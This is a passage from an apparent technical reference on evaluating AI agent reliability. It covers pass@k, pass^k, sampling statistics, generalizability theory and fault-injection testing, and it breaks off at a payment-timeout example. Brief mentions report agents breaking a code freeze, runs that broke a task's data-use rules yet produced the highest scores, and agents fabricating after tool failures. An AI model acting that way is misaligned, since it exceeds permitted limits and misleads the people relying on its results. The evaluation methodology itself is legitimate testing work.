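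Runs of a single task can also differ in ways the tester doesn't see. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the example of a shared cache, and shows that such hidden conditions make pass^k higher than the success rate raised to the power of k. Suppose a server is busy half the time, and the agent succeeds on 60% of runs when it is busy and on all runs when it is quiet. The overall success rate is 80%. If the tester does five runs in one sitting and the server's state stays the same throughout, the chance that all five succeed is about 54%, compared with 33% if the state changed at random between runs. It is probably worth spreading the runs over several days.

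### From τ-bench to Thinkingbox

Yao and colleagues reported the first pass^k results in June 2024. The best model they tested, GPT-4o, succeeded in 61.2% of its runs on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%, which looked bad for a customer service agent. Still, pass^8 would have been only 2% if every task had a 61.2% chance of success, so GPT-4o could evidently do some of the tasks almost every time.

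Thinkingbox is more recent and gives more detailed results because Li and colleagues ran 507 tasks 20 times each. The last three columns of the table below show numbers of tasks.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Passed all 20 runs | Passed some | Passed none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
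| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

Opus 5 passed 241 tasks in all 20 runs. If it had a 66.5% chance of passing each task, its pass^20 would be about 0.03%, and it would probably not have passed any task all 20 times. Its successes are concentrated in tasks that it nearly always solves, and its average pass rate on the 160 tasks with mixed results is about 60%.

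GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are much like agents A and B from the start of this reference. Their average success rates differ by at most a point, but Astra gets the same result in all 20 runs on three quarters of the tasks, while Kimi-K3's results vary between runs on four fifths of them.

The published pass^20 figures are 47.53% for Opus 5, 17.60% for Kimi-K3 and 10.93% for Qwen3.8-27B, but they don't all seem to use the same estimate. Li and colleagues say they used the shortcut because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, so it can't separate models on hard tasks. When k and N are both 20, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks passed in all 20 runs, which is 13.4% for Kimi-K3 and 7.5% for Qwen3.8-27B. For Opus 5 it is 241/507, which matches the published figure. The shortcut would have given at least 47.6% if even one other task had 19 successes, so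 the Opus 5 figure seems to be the unbiased estimate. The number of tasks passed in all 20 runs is a safer basis for comparing the models.

Li and colleagues also count a run as failed if it hits a technical fault, such as a failed request to the model's server. Like a simulated user's random mistakes, these faults have little effect on pass@1 but can lower pass^20 a lot.

Comparing all three metrics can show how a change affected an agent. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on tasks outside the benchmark, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs. Its pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu, who also worked on Thinkingbox, then compared the two versions and found that pass@20 was almost the same, while pass^k appeared higher after training. So the training mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already do sometimes. The observed success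 rate rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126, though some of these changes happened by chance.

### How the failed runs failed

Li and colleagues used software to sort failed runs into four types. The averages below cover 14 models.

| Type of failure | Average | Claude Opus 5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool usage: the agent doesn't recover from a tool error, a refused action or a failed lookup | 79.9% | 96.4% | 78.6% |
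| Wrong update: the agent changes the database, but incorrectly | 10.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Incomplete resolution: the agent ends with a question open or a confirmation missing | 7.0% | 0.8% | 16.1% |
| No change: the agent finds the information but never acts on it | 2.9% | 0.8% | 3.2% |

In one tool-usage failure, a bank employee who could read an admin panel asked for permission to edit it. The bank's policy is to treat an upgrade as a new access request, but the agent instead called the tool that grants access. The tool returned an error because the employee already had access to that application, and the agent never recovered.

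The 80% share for tool usage failures probably overstates the importance of tools. The software checks for that type first and stops at the first match, so if an agent fails to find a customer and then changes the wrong customer's record, the run counts as a tool usage failure. Li and colleagues describe the types as observable signs of failure, which may not be the cause. Yao and colleagues read 36 failed GPT-4o runs by hand in 2024. In about 55% of them, the agent had entered a wrong detail in a tool call or given the customer wrong or incomplete information. In another 25% it had made a wrong decision about the rules, and in 19% it had dealt with only part of the request.

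Repeated runs also make it possible to sort failures by whether the agent ever passes the task. About 62% of Opus 5's failed runs come from the 106 tasks it never passed, while 14% of Kimi-K3's come from the 31 it never passed. Those 106 tasks are a good place for a developer working with Opus 5 to start, because something goes wrong in them every time. Kimi-K3 passed at least 75 of them at least once, since it failed only 31 tasks completely. Unless the grader was wrong, those 75 are possible, and Opus 5 has some consistent problem with them. Broken tasks therefore can't be the main explanation, although Anthropic warns that a task is usually broken when a strong model never succeeds in many attempts.

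### Choosing k, and a way to misuse pass@k

Pass@k makes any agent look good if k is large enough. *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (Brooker, 2026) gives the example of a 20-sided die that "passes" on one number. Its pass@100 is 99.4%, although it fails 95% of the time. Pass^k instead falls as k grows. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^3 of 51% and a pass^20 of 1%.

So k should depend on how people will use the agent. If a programmer is willing to look at three suggested patches, pass@3 is the right metric, and pass@20 isn't useful to her. For pass^k there is often no natural choice, and a tester can publish the whole curve from k = 1 upwards, or the number of tasks that the agent always, sometimes and never completes. Scores with different values of k aren't comparable. For example, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues,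 2026) reports a pass^10 of about 36% and a pass@10 of about 78% for a GPT-5 agent that operates a desktop computer, and neither figure can be compared with a pass^8 from τ-bench or a pass^20 from Thinkingbox.

A worse mistake is to count unit tests as runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes coding benchmarks that do this with the tests for a single submission. If the code passes 4 of 10 tests, the formula gives a pass@5 of 0.976. If it passes 2 of 5, the formula gives 1.000. Both submissions pass 40% of their tests, and neither works. The unit tests all check the same piece of code, so they don't measure what the agent would do on another attempt.

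In a simulated benchmark of ten tasks and three invented agents, this error produced scores between 0.96 and 0.98, when the correct values were between 0 and 0.125. The simulation shows how large the error can get, but not how common it is. In a small trial on five real software repairs, the agent's code passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but fully solved only one of the five.

Jiang and colleagues instead propose *reliability@k*, but the name is misleading. The metric is pass@k with the runs counted properly, so it still requires only one success. With k = 5, an agent that fails four of eight runs gets a perfect score.

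### When the agent may try again

Kimi-K3's pass@20 of 93.89% depends on a grader that uses the right answer to identify successful runs, and on software that restores the database before every attempt. A real company may not have these, so it may not be able to let the model try until it succeeds.

Many failures go unnoticed without the grader. Li and colleagues reanalyzed 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and found that in 67% of them, the agent had ended the conversation normally after making at least one change, and its last tool result contained no explicit error. Software that retried only after a visible fault would have accepted these runs as successes.

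The effect of an imperfect checker can be calculated. In the setting of *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), an agent keeps trying until a checker accepts the result or N attempts are used up. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, a the chance that the checker accepts a correct result, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The checker accepts an attempt with probability q = pa + (1 − p)f, and the chance of ending with an accepted, correct result is

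(pa / q) × (1 − (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the chance of success can't rise above pa / q. For a task with p = 0.5 and a checker that accepts 90% of correct results and 20% of wrong ones, the chance of success is 45% with one attempt and 74% with up to three, and it never exceeds 82%. On a harder task with p = 0.1, the limit is 33%, and two out of three accepted results are wrong. With a perfect checker, repeated attempts would eventually solve both tasks.

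*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in programming tasks, with unit tests as the checker. When the researchers penalized accepting faulty code, extra attempts soon stopped helping and then made things worse. The easy tasks were solved within a few tries, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a wrong answer was more likely to pass the tests. Asking an LLM judge to evaluate the same result several times may not help, since it will often repeat the same mistake.

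A real company also can't reset its database after a failed run. In 43% of the failed Thinkingbox runs, the database contained something that should not have been there, such as a duplicate record. If an agent refunds the wrong order and then the right one on a second try, pass@20 counts that as a success in the sandbox, but at a real company the first refund has still gone out.

Retrying is fine when an attempt has no lasting effects and there is a reliable way to check whether it worked. An agent can repeat a flight search any number of times. A coding agent can write five versions of a function in a sandbox and keep one that passes good tests. Brooker accepts pass@k for cases like this, where the task is simple, the checker is reliable and no person is waiting. Milletarì and Kundu object that retrying a long task can take a lot of time and computing power.

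Clearer instructions sometimes help an agent more than retries do. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let desktop agents retry up to five times, telling them only that they had failed. This raised the GPT-5 agent's success rate from 57.6% to 64.5%. Rewriting the instructions to state exactly what the grader required raised it to 68.1% without retries. For Kimi 2.5, retries helped more than clearer instructions (62.3% against 55.5%). Both agents did best, at about 73%, when a simulated user explained what was wrong after each failure. All of these gains relied on information from the benchmark's grader. A real user could supply some of it, but only after noticing the mistake.

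A company that plans to use retries can test them by treating the retry loop as part of the agent. Each run then includes every attempt the agent would make in practice, with its real checker and no reset between attempts. The grader checks the database only at the end, so any damage from the first attempt counts against the agent, and pass@1 and pass^k measure the results customers would get.

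## How many tasks and runs a reliability claim needs

An agent that moves Ana's flight correctly in five out of five runs may still be unreliable, because an agent with a 60% success rate will do the same about 8% of the time. To say how reliable an agent is, a tester must work out which success rates the results rule out. That depends on the number of runs, the number of tasks, and how closely the tasks are related.

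### What a clean record rules out

If the agent succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of five successes in a row is p<sup>5</sup>. The lowest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p<sup>5</sup> = 0.05, so p = 0.05<sup>1/5</sup> ≈ 0.55

An agent with a success rate below 55% would pass five out of five runs less than 5% of the time, so five passes rule out those rates but not 60% or 70%. Ten passes in ten runs rule out rates below 74%, and twenty in twenty rule out rates below 86%. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 Thinkingbox tasks in all 20 runs, but its true success rate on any one of them could easily be 90%.

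It takes many more runs to show that failures are rare. If the agent fails with probability f, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. To show at 95% confidence that f is below 1%, the tester needs enough runs that an agent with a 1% failure rate would probably have failed at least once:

0.99<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

To show with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 independent runs without a failure. For a failure rate below 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995. The *rule of three* approximates these figures: after n clean runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The rule comes from solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate f, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small.

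*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to tests of whether models give harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests has a 73% chance of giving none on the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT. Likewise, if Replit's agent broke a code freeze once in 10,000 sessions, there would be a 97% chance of seeing no violations in 299 test runs.

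The tester also has to choose the number of runs in advance and count all of them. Someone who throws out every batch with a failure and starts again will eventually get 299 clean runs, even from an agent that fails more than 1% of the time. A test that allows one failure needs 473 runs to support the same 1% limit.

### Two sources of uncertainty

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, and it is uncertain for two reasons. The agent's results on each task vary from run to run, and a different selection of tasks might have been easier or harder. Milletarì and Kundu combine the two in one formula:

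Var(p̄) = (τ<sup>2</sup> + E[σ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>]) / M

- p̄ is the average success rate over M tasks.
- τ<sup>2</sup> is the *between-task variance*, which measures how much the agent's true success probability differs from task to task.
- σ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup> is the *within-task variance*, the uncertainty in the measured success rate of task i. It equals ρ<sub>i</sub>(1 − ρ<sub>i</sub>)/N, where ρ<sub>i</sub> is the true success probability and N is the number of runs per task.
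- E[ ] means the average over tasks.

The *standard error* is the square root of Var(p̄), and an approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. Adding tasks shrinks both parts of the variance, but adding runs per task shrinks only the within-task part, because N appears nowhere else.

Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with simulated data. They drew a success probability between 0 and 1 for each of 20 tasks and simulated 20 runs per task. The average success rate was 48.25%. Treating the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks gives a standard error of √(0.4825 × 0.5175 / 400), or about 0.025, and an interval from 43% to 53%. The correct standard error is 0.073, which gives an interval from 34% to 63%.

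The within-task part alone would give a standard error of only 0.020, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from having just 20 tasks. Running each task a million times would lower the standard error from 0.073 to about 0.071, while doubling the number of tasks would lower it to about 0.052.

A tester can also get the interval without a formula by *resampling by task*, a form of the bootstrap. A program picks 20 tasks at random from the 20, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the runs of each task it picks and calculates the average. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the averages is the 95% confidence interval. The same procedure works for pass^k. Picking individual runs instead of whole tasks would repeat the mistake of treating 400 runs as 400 tasks. With as few as 20 tasks, even resampling by task tends to give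 intervals that are slightly too narrow.

### These tasks, or tasks like them

If the 20 tasks are the requests the airline gets most often, and it only wants to know how the agent handles those, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty and the standard error is 0.020. The standard error is 0.073 if the airline treats the 20 tasks as a sample and wants to know how the agent handles requests like them.

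The US standards agency NIST calls the first quantity *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*. Its *New Report*, which announced guidance on the subject, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It is often unclear which of the two a published error bar refers to.

The guidance *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) tests a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each language model, then uses both to predict the results. On data from 22 models and three benchmarks, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than averaging did, but it requires more assumptions.

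The method also separates the two kinds of variance. The models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about logical fallacies. On the tables, the results varied more between questions but were more consistent for each question, which is the same difference as between agents A and B.

Neither interval accounts for the possibility that the tasks differ from real requests. If the test contains no bookings with infants, more runs won't show how the agent handles such bookings.

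### When tasks or failures are related

The standard error formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws, and the figure of 299 runs assumes that the runs are independent too. Suppose an agent always handles 98% of an airline's requests correctly and always fails the other 2%. A tester who runs 299 random tasks once each will almost certainly see a failure. Another tester runs 23 random tasks 13 times each, also 299 runs. The chance that the agent passes all 23 tasks is 0.98<sup>23</sup>, or 63%, and this tester would then wrongly conclude that the failure rate is below 1%.

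Different tasks can also be related. In τ²-bench's phone-support tasks, the same fault appears in many combinations, and coding benchmarks take many tasks from the same software project. If the tasks come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of r, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

If 400 tasks come in groups of ten, with a correlation of only 0.1 between results in the same group, the variance of the average score is 1.9 times what it would be if the tasks were independent. The 400 tasks then give about as precise an estimate as 210 independent ones.

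*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated eight equally good systems on 40 software projects with ten tasks each. Treating the tasks as independent led to a false finding that at least one system was better than another in 18.8% of simulations, while testers usually aim for 5%. The remedy is to resample whole projects instead of single tasks. Failures with a common cause aren't independent either, so 30 runs in a row ruined by a server outage are closer to one failure than to 30.

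### Comparing two agents

A comparison between two agents is usually more precise if both do the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for both, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the tester subtracts one result from the other, task by task:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the agents tend to succeed on the same tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how large a difference between two models must be to be statistically significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that solve about half of the problems, the threshold is about 11 percentage points if the tester ignores the pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and many runs per problem.

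So extra runs help much more here than they did in the example with 20 simulated tasks. Pairing removes much of the between-task variance, and Wang found across many benchmarks that most of what remains is usually run-to-run noise. Some uncertainty about the tasks remains, though. If one model always answers the same 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another always answers the same 52 correctly, there is no run-to-run noise, but the second model may well do worse on the next 100 questions.

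Researchers have measured run-to-run noise most thoroughly on coding tasks. In the 60,000 runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best and worst of ten passes through the same 500 tasks differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. The median standard deviation between passes was 1.5 points. The number of passes each agent needs is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (σ / Δ)<sup>2</sup>

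where σ is the standard deviation between passes and Δ is the true difference between the agents. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ at 1.5 points, a 2-point difference takes 9 passes per agent, or 9,000 runs in total, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Even then, the result applies only to those 500 tasks, since the calculation leaves out between-task variance.

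*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) did a similar calculation for methods that improve an agent automatically by revising it repeatedly. Across nine papers on such methods, the median reported improvement was 3.4 points. To detect a difference of that size on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, a researcher would have to run each method from the start 23 times. A quarter of the reported improvements were 1.2 points or less, and detecting those would take at least 181 runs of each method.

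A company testing agents on its own task faces the same problem. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested six combinations of agent software and model, running each 52 times on the task of improving a program that predicts which flights will leave late. Each resulting program was scored by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The six average scores were within 0.0095 of one another, while identical runs of a typical combination had a standard deviation of 0.0107. With three runs of each, the weaker of two combinations came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling them apart reliably would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

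The best single run would have been an even worse guide, because ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on using data, and those ten included the seven highest scores.

Noise may be concentrated in certain tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, so the score alone would not have revealed that half the cases were unstable. Some of the 15 cases it always passed may be unstable too, since five passes rule out only success rates below 55%.

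### Whether leaderboard ranks hold up

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, compared all 45 pairs of the ten highest-ranked entries on SWE-bench Verified, the same 500 coding tasks that Bjarnason and colleagues used. Huang gave the 12 software projects in the test equal weight and called a difference stable if it was at least 2 points, its 95% interval excluded zero, and the equal weighting didn't change the conclusion. Only five pairs met all three criteria. The result for another pair depended on how the projects were weighted, and for the other 39 the evidence was insufficient or the gap was under 2 points.

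Even these five differences may be due to chance. If all ten entries were equally good, 45 comparisons at 95% confidence would produce about two false positives on average. When Huang widened the intervals to account for testing all 45 pairs, none of the differences remained statistically significant.

A leaderboard can show uncertainty about the order of agents by giving each one a range of ranks. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* starts the range at 1 plus the number of agents demonstrably better, and ends it at the total number of agents minus the number demonstrably worse. In a field of ten, an agent demonstrably worse than two others and demonstrably better than three would rank from third to seventh. In the top ten on SWE-bench Verified, no entry is demonstrably better than another, so each would rank from first to tenth.

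Other leaderboards separate agents better. On AgentRewardBench, a set of web tasks with expert grades, four of six comparisons were stable. Huang also selected ten agents for being at the top, and agents with larger gaps between their scores are easier to tell apart.

A ranking can also fail to carry over to new tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) collected published correlations between rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Across six agent benchmarks, they ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. In a study that compared public with hidden tests, the correlation was 0.69 for planning and −0.13 for execution. The execution figure comes from only 13 entries, with an interval of about −0.64 to 0.45, so it shows little more than that a high public rank didn't guarantee a high hidden one.

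### Generalizability theory

Leaderboards are often used to choose a model, but the entries are models inside particular scaffolds. Psychologists ran into a similar problem with exams, where a grade depends on the student, the questions and the examiner. They developed *generalizability theory* to measure how much each of these contributes. The analyst first decides what the scores are supposed to compare. Differences that belong to it count as signal, and anything else that could change the order counts as noise. Reliability is the signal's share of the total variance:

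reliability = signal / (signal + noise)

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied this to 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, their formula is

R = V<sub>M</sub> / (V<sub>M</sub> + V<sub>MT</sub>/t + V<sub>MS</sub>/s + V<sub>rest</sub>/(ts))

where t is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. V<sub>M</sub> is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. V<sub>MT</sub> measures how far some models do better on particular tasks, V<sub>MS</sub> how far some do better in particular scaffolds, and V<sub>rest</sub> is everything else. A task that is equally hard for every model doesn't appear, because it can't change their order.

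Suppose V<sub>M</sub> is 1, V<sub>MT</sub> is 2, V<sub>MS</sub> is 1 and V<sub>rest</sub> is 3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.04 + 0.5 + 0.03), or about 0.64. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because adding tasks doesn't reduce the 0.5 from the scaffolds. Six scaffolds with the original 50 tasks would raise it to 0.82.

The same pattern appears in the real data. On the nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the underlying models. Unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test that already has 300 tasks, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

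An airline that plans to deploy a particular model in a particular scaffold can therefore trust these rankings much more than one that plans to put the winning model into its own software. Hardy and colleagues also found that scores were less reliable than rankings, which matters to a company that requires, say, 90% success before release. Since each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, the effect of scaffolds is uncertain. For example, one measure of how well scaffolds agree on the order of the models was 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

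Rankings of models on agent work in general are more reliable when the tasks come from several benchmarks. With the same number of tasks, the projected reliability was about 0.44 on a single benchmark and 0.75 across all nine. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark, enough for a target reliability of about 0.71, would cost an estimated $8,144, or 83% less. Matching the reliability of the full set would cost around $19,000, or about 60% less.

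A ranking can be highly reliable and still be wrong. For example, one of the nine benchmarks, τ-bench's airline test, has a faulty answer key that could produce a stable but incorrect ranking.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the airline can afford 1,000 runs and expects an average success rate of about 70%. The variance of a single run's result is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. From a small trial, the airline estimates that 0.10 of this is between-task variance, so the other 0.11 comes from variation between runs. The formula from Milletarì and Kundu becomes

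Var(p̄) = 0.10/M + 0.11/1,000

The second part is the same however the airline divides the runs, so using as many tasks as possible, with one run each, gives the most precise average. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves the equivalent result for tests that use many variants of a coding task.

| Tasks × runs | Margin of error, average success | Margin of error, pass^5 | A clean record on one task rules out rates below |
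|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | ±2.8 points | – | 5% |
| 500 × 2 | ±3.5 points | – | 22% |
| 200 × 5 | ±4.8 points | ±6.9 points | 55% |
| 100 × 10 | ±6.5 points | ±8.7 points | 74% |
| 50 × 20 | ±9.0 points | ±11.6 points | 86% |

The margins are for 95% confidence and apply to tasks like these. For pass^5, we also assume that the tasks' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The standard estimate of pass^5 needs at least five runs per task, and exactly five gives the smallest margin, because running each task more often would mean testing fewer tasks. Twenty runs per task are worthwhile mainly when the airline wants to know which tasks are unreliable.

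*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also warns against repeating everything by default. It compared ways to spend a fixed number of model calls on multiple-choice questions. Asking each question three times in the same words gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from choosing between more questions, more wordings and more repeats.

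But without repeats, a tester can't tell how much results vary between runs. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, propose repeating only some of the tasks. In their example, a tester wants the score for 880 coding tasks with five runs each but can do only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. The tester runs every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. If the two results nearly always agree, the missing runs probably wouldn't have changed the score much, so the confidence interval can be narrower. In 15 of 16 tests with recorded results, this method gave narrower intervals on average than picking 1,100 runs at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

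The table also treats tasks as free. If writing and checking a task costs c<sub>task</sub> and a run costs c<sub>run</sub>, the most precise average for the money comes from about this many runs per task:

N = √( (c<sub>task</sub> / c<sub>run</sub>) × (0.11 / 0.10) )

At $40 per task and $1 per run, N is 6.6, so the airline should run each task about seven times. A budget of $4,700 then pays for 100 tasks with seven runs each and gives a margin of ±6.7 points. The same budget would give ±8.4 points with 114 tasks run once each, and ±7.2 with 78 tasks run 20 times each. The exact number of runs seems to make little difference to the margin if each task is run more than once.

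The airline can also divide the runs unevenly. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a two-stage plan in which every task first gets a few runs, and the tasks with the most variable results then get most of the rest. This makes the score on these particular tasks more precise but does not reduce between-task variance. The airline must weight the results so that each task still counts equally, or the unstable tasks will dominate the average.

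If an agent attempts 100 tasks seven times each and never moves the wrong passenger's booking, the rule of three suggests that it makes this mistake in fewer than about 0.4% of runs. That limit assumes the 700 runs are independent, but seven runs of one task probably share the same weaknesses. Counting the 100 tasks instead is more cautious and gives an upper limit of about 3%.

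## Testing agents with reworded requests and broken tools

If an agent moves Ana's flight correctly in 20 out of 20 runs, all with the same opening request and working tools, we still don't know what it will do when a passenger writes "the 14th" instead of "Saturday", or when the flight search times out.

Testers therefore disturb the conditions on purpose. A perturbation, such as a paraphrased request, doesn't change the correct outcome, but an injected fault may. For example, if the airline's access to its payment system has expired, the agent can't complete the requested change and should say so. The task then needs a second answer key.

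| Disturbance | In the flight-change task | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased request | "Please put me on Saturday's plane instead" | Make the same change |
| Renamed or reordered data fields | The search returns "arrival" where it used to return "landing time" | Read the same value |
| Changed tool interface | The change tool rejects a parameter name that used to work | Read the error and correct the call |
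| Timeout | The search doesn't reply | Try again, if repeating the call is safe |
| Rate limit | The search demands a 20-second pause | Wait, then try again |
| Expired credentials | The payment system refuses access | Stop and tell Ana |
| Partial or malformed reply | The search returns one of three flights, or garbled text | Notice, then ask again or look elsewhere |
| Stale data | The search shows a seat that sold an hour ago | Confirm the seat before giving up Friday's |

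### Metamorphic testing and chaos engineering

Testing with paraphrases comes from *metamorphic testing*, which software researchers proposed in 1998 for programs whose correct output nobody knows. For example, a tester may not know every Saturday flight from London to Paris, but adding the condition "lands before 6 pm" to a search for those flights should only remove results. If a new flight appears, the search has a bug. A rule like this about how two outputs must relate is called a *metamorphic relation*. Researchers have tested self-driving software this way by rotating or blurring the camera images.

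Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (January 2026) applies the idea to agents by comparing final states. Two wordings of one request should leave the same booking in the database, even if the agent takes different steps and writes different replies. In principle, the comparison works for requests without an answer key, though an agent that makes the same mistake with both wordings will pass.

Runs can also end differently by chance. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 tasks. Two undisturbed runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. So if two wordings of a request give the same result 60% of the time, that is little evidence that the wording matters.

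Engineers have long broken systems on purpose to test how they handle failures. Netflix popularized this as *chaos engineering*, which means causing failures in live systems to check that the service keeps running. Agent testers have borrowed the method but mostly use it in test environments, because an agent may respond to a broken tool by, for example, charging someone's card twice.

### Injecting a fault, step by step

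Testers usually inject faults between the agent and the tool. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) built MCP-Injector, which intercepts each call to tools that use the Model Context Protocol. It can return an error without contacting the tool, delay the call, or let it through and alter the reply. Neither the agent nor the tool needs any changes. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) instead cause some faults in the underlying system. For example, they remove the permissions on a file so that the agent gets a genuine error from the operating system.

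The tester then decides when the fault fires. It can hit the first call to a particular tool, so that every agent meets it at the same point. Or it can hit each call at random with probability λ, in which case longer tasks meet more faults, as *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out. The chance of at least one fault in n calls is

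1 − (1 − λ)<sup>n</sup>

If each tool call has a fault with probability λ = 0.1, the chance of at least one fault is 27% for a task with three calls and 65% for one with ten. An agent that makes extra calls to check its own work also encounters more faults, so this method can penalize careful agents.

Faults also differ in persistence. A *transient* fault goes away, a *permanent* one stays until somebody repairs the tool, and an *intermittent* one comes and goes. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, a permission error never clears, while a timeout has a one-half chance of clearing on each retry. An agent that retries up to three times will therefore get past the timeout 87.5% of the time.

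Finally, the tester has to define proper recovery. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, match the response to the error. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct it if the error names a wrong value, and stop and tell the user if neither can work. Some errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, whose benchmark is called ToolMaze, also accept switching to an equivalent tool. They calculate

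recovery rate = runs with a valid recovery / runs in which the agent met the fault

A fault may never occur in some runs, so the results depend on whether those runs are counted. Kraishan removed a tool that the reference solution used, but agents encountered this fault in only 71% of runs because they never called the tool in the others.

To check a fix, a developer needs to reproduce the same fault. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a system that records an agent's run with real tools and replays it with one tool reply altered. Once the agent does something that isn't in the recording, its calls go to the real tools, so it is safer to use test copies of them.

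### A payment that times out after it succeeds

Suppose the agent asks the payment service to charge Ana $60. The service charges her card, but its reply gets lost and the agent sees only a timeout. A careless agent assumes the charge failed and sends the request again. The service treats this as a new charge, so Ana pays $120 in total.

The agent would get the same timeout if the request had never arrived or were still on its way. The table shows how many times Ana pays in each case.

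| What the agent does | Request never arrived | Charged, reply lost | Request still on its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the charge again | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Looks up her charges and resends only if there are none | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Resends with the same idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stops and reports that the payment is uncertain | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An *idempotency key* is a label attached to a request. If the service has already received a request with the same key, it returns the original result instead of charging again. This works only if the first request included the key too.

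Checking before resending fails in the last column because the lookup finds no charge yet. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't solve this unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. Until a late charge becomes visible, the agent can't tell a delayed request from a lost one. If it would resend a lost request within ten minutes, it will also resend a delayed one, and the original will create a second charge if it arrives later.

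To test for this, Li built LIMBO, a sandbox with six simulated services. It pairs the same visible error with different hidden outcomes, then counts every effect in a ledger. Comparing final balances could miss a double charge that the agent later refunded, but the ledger records it. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

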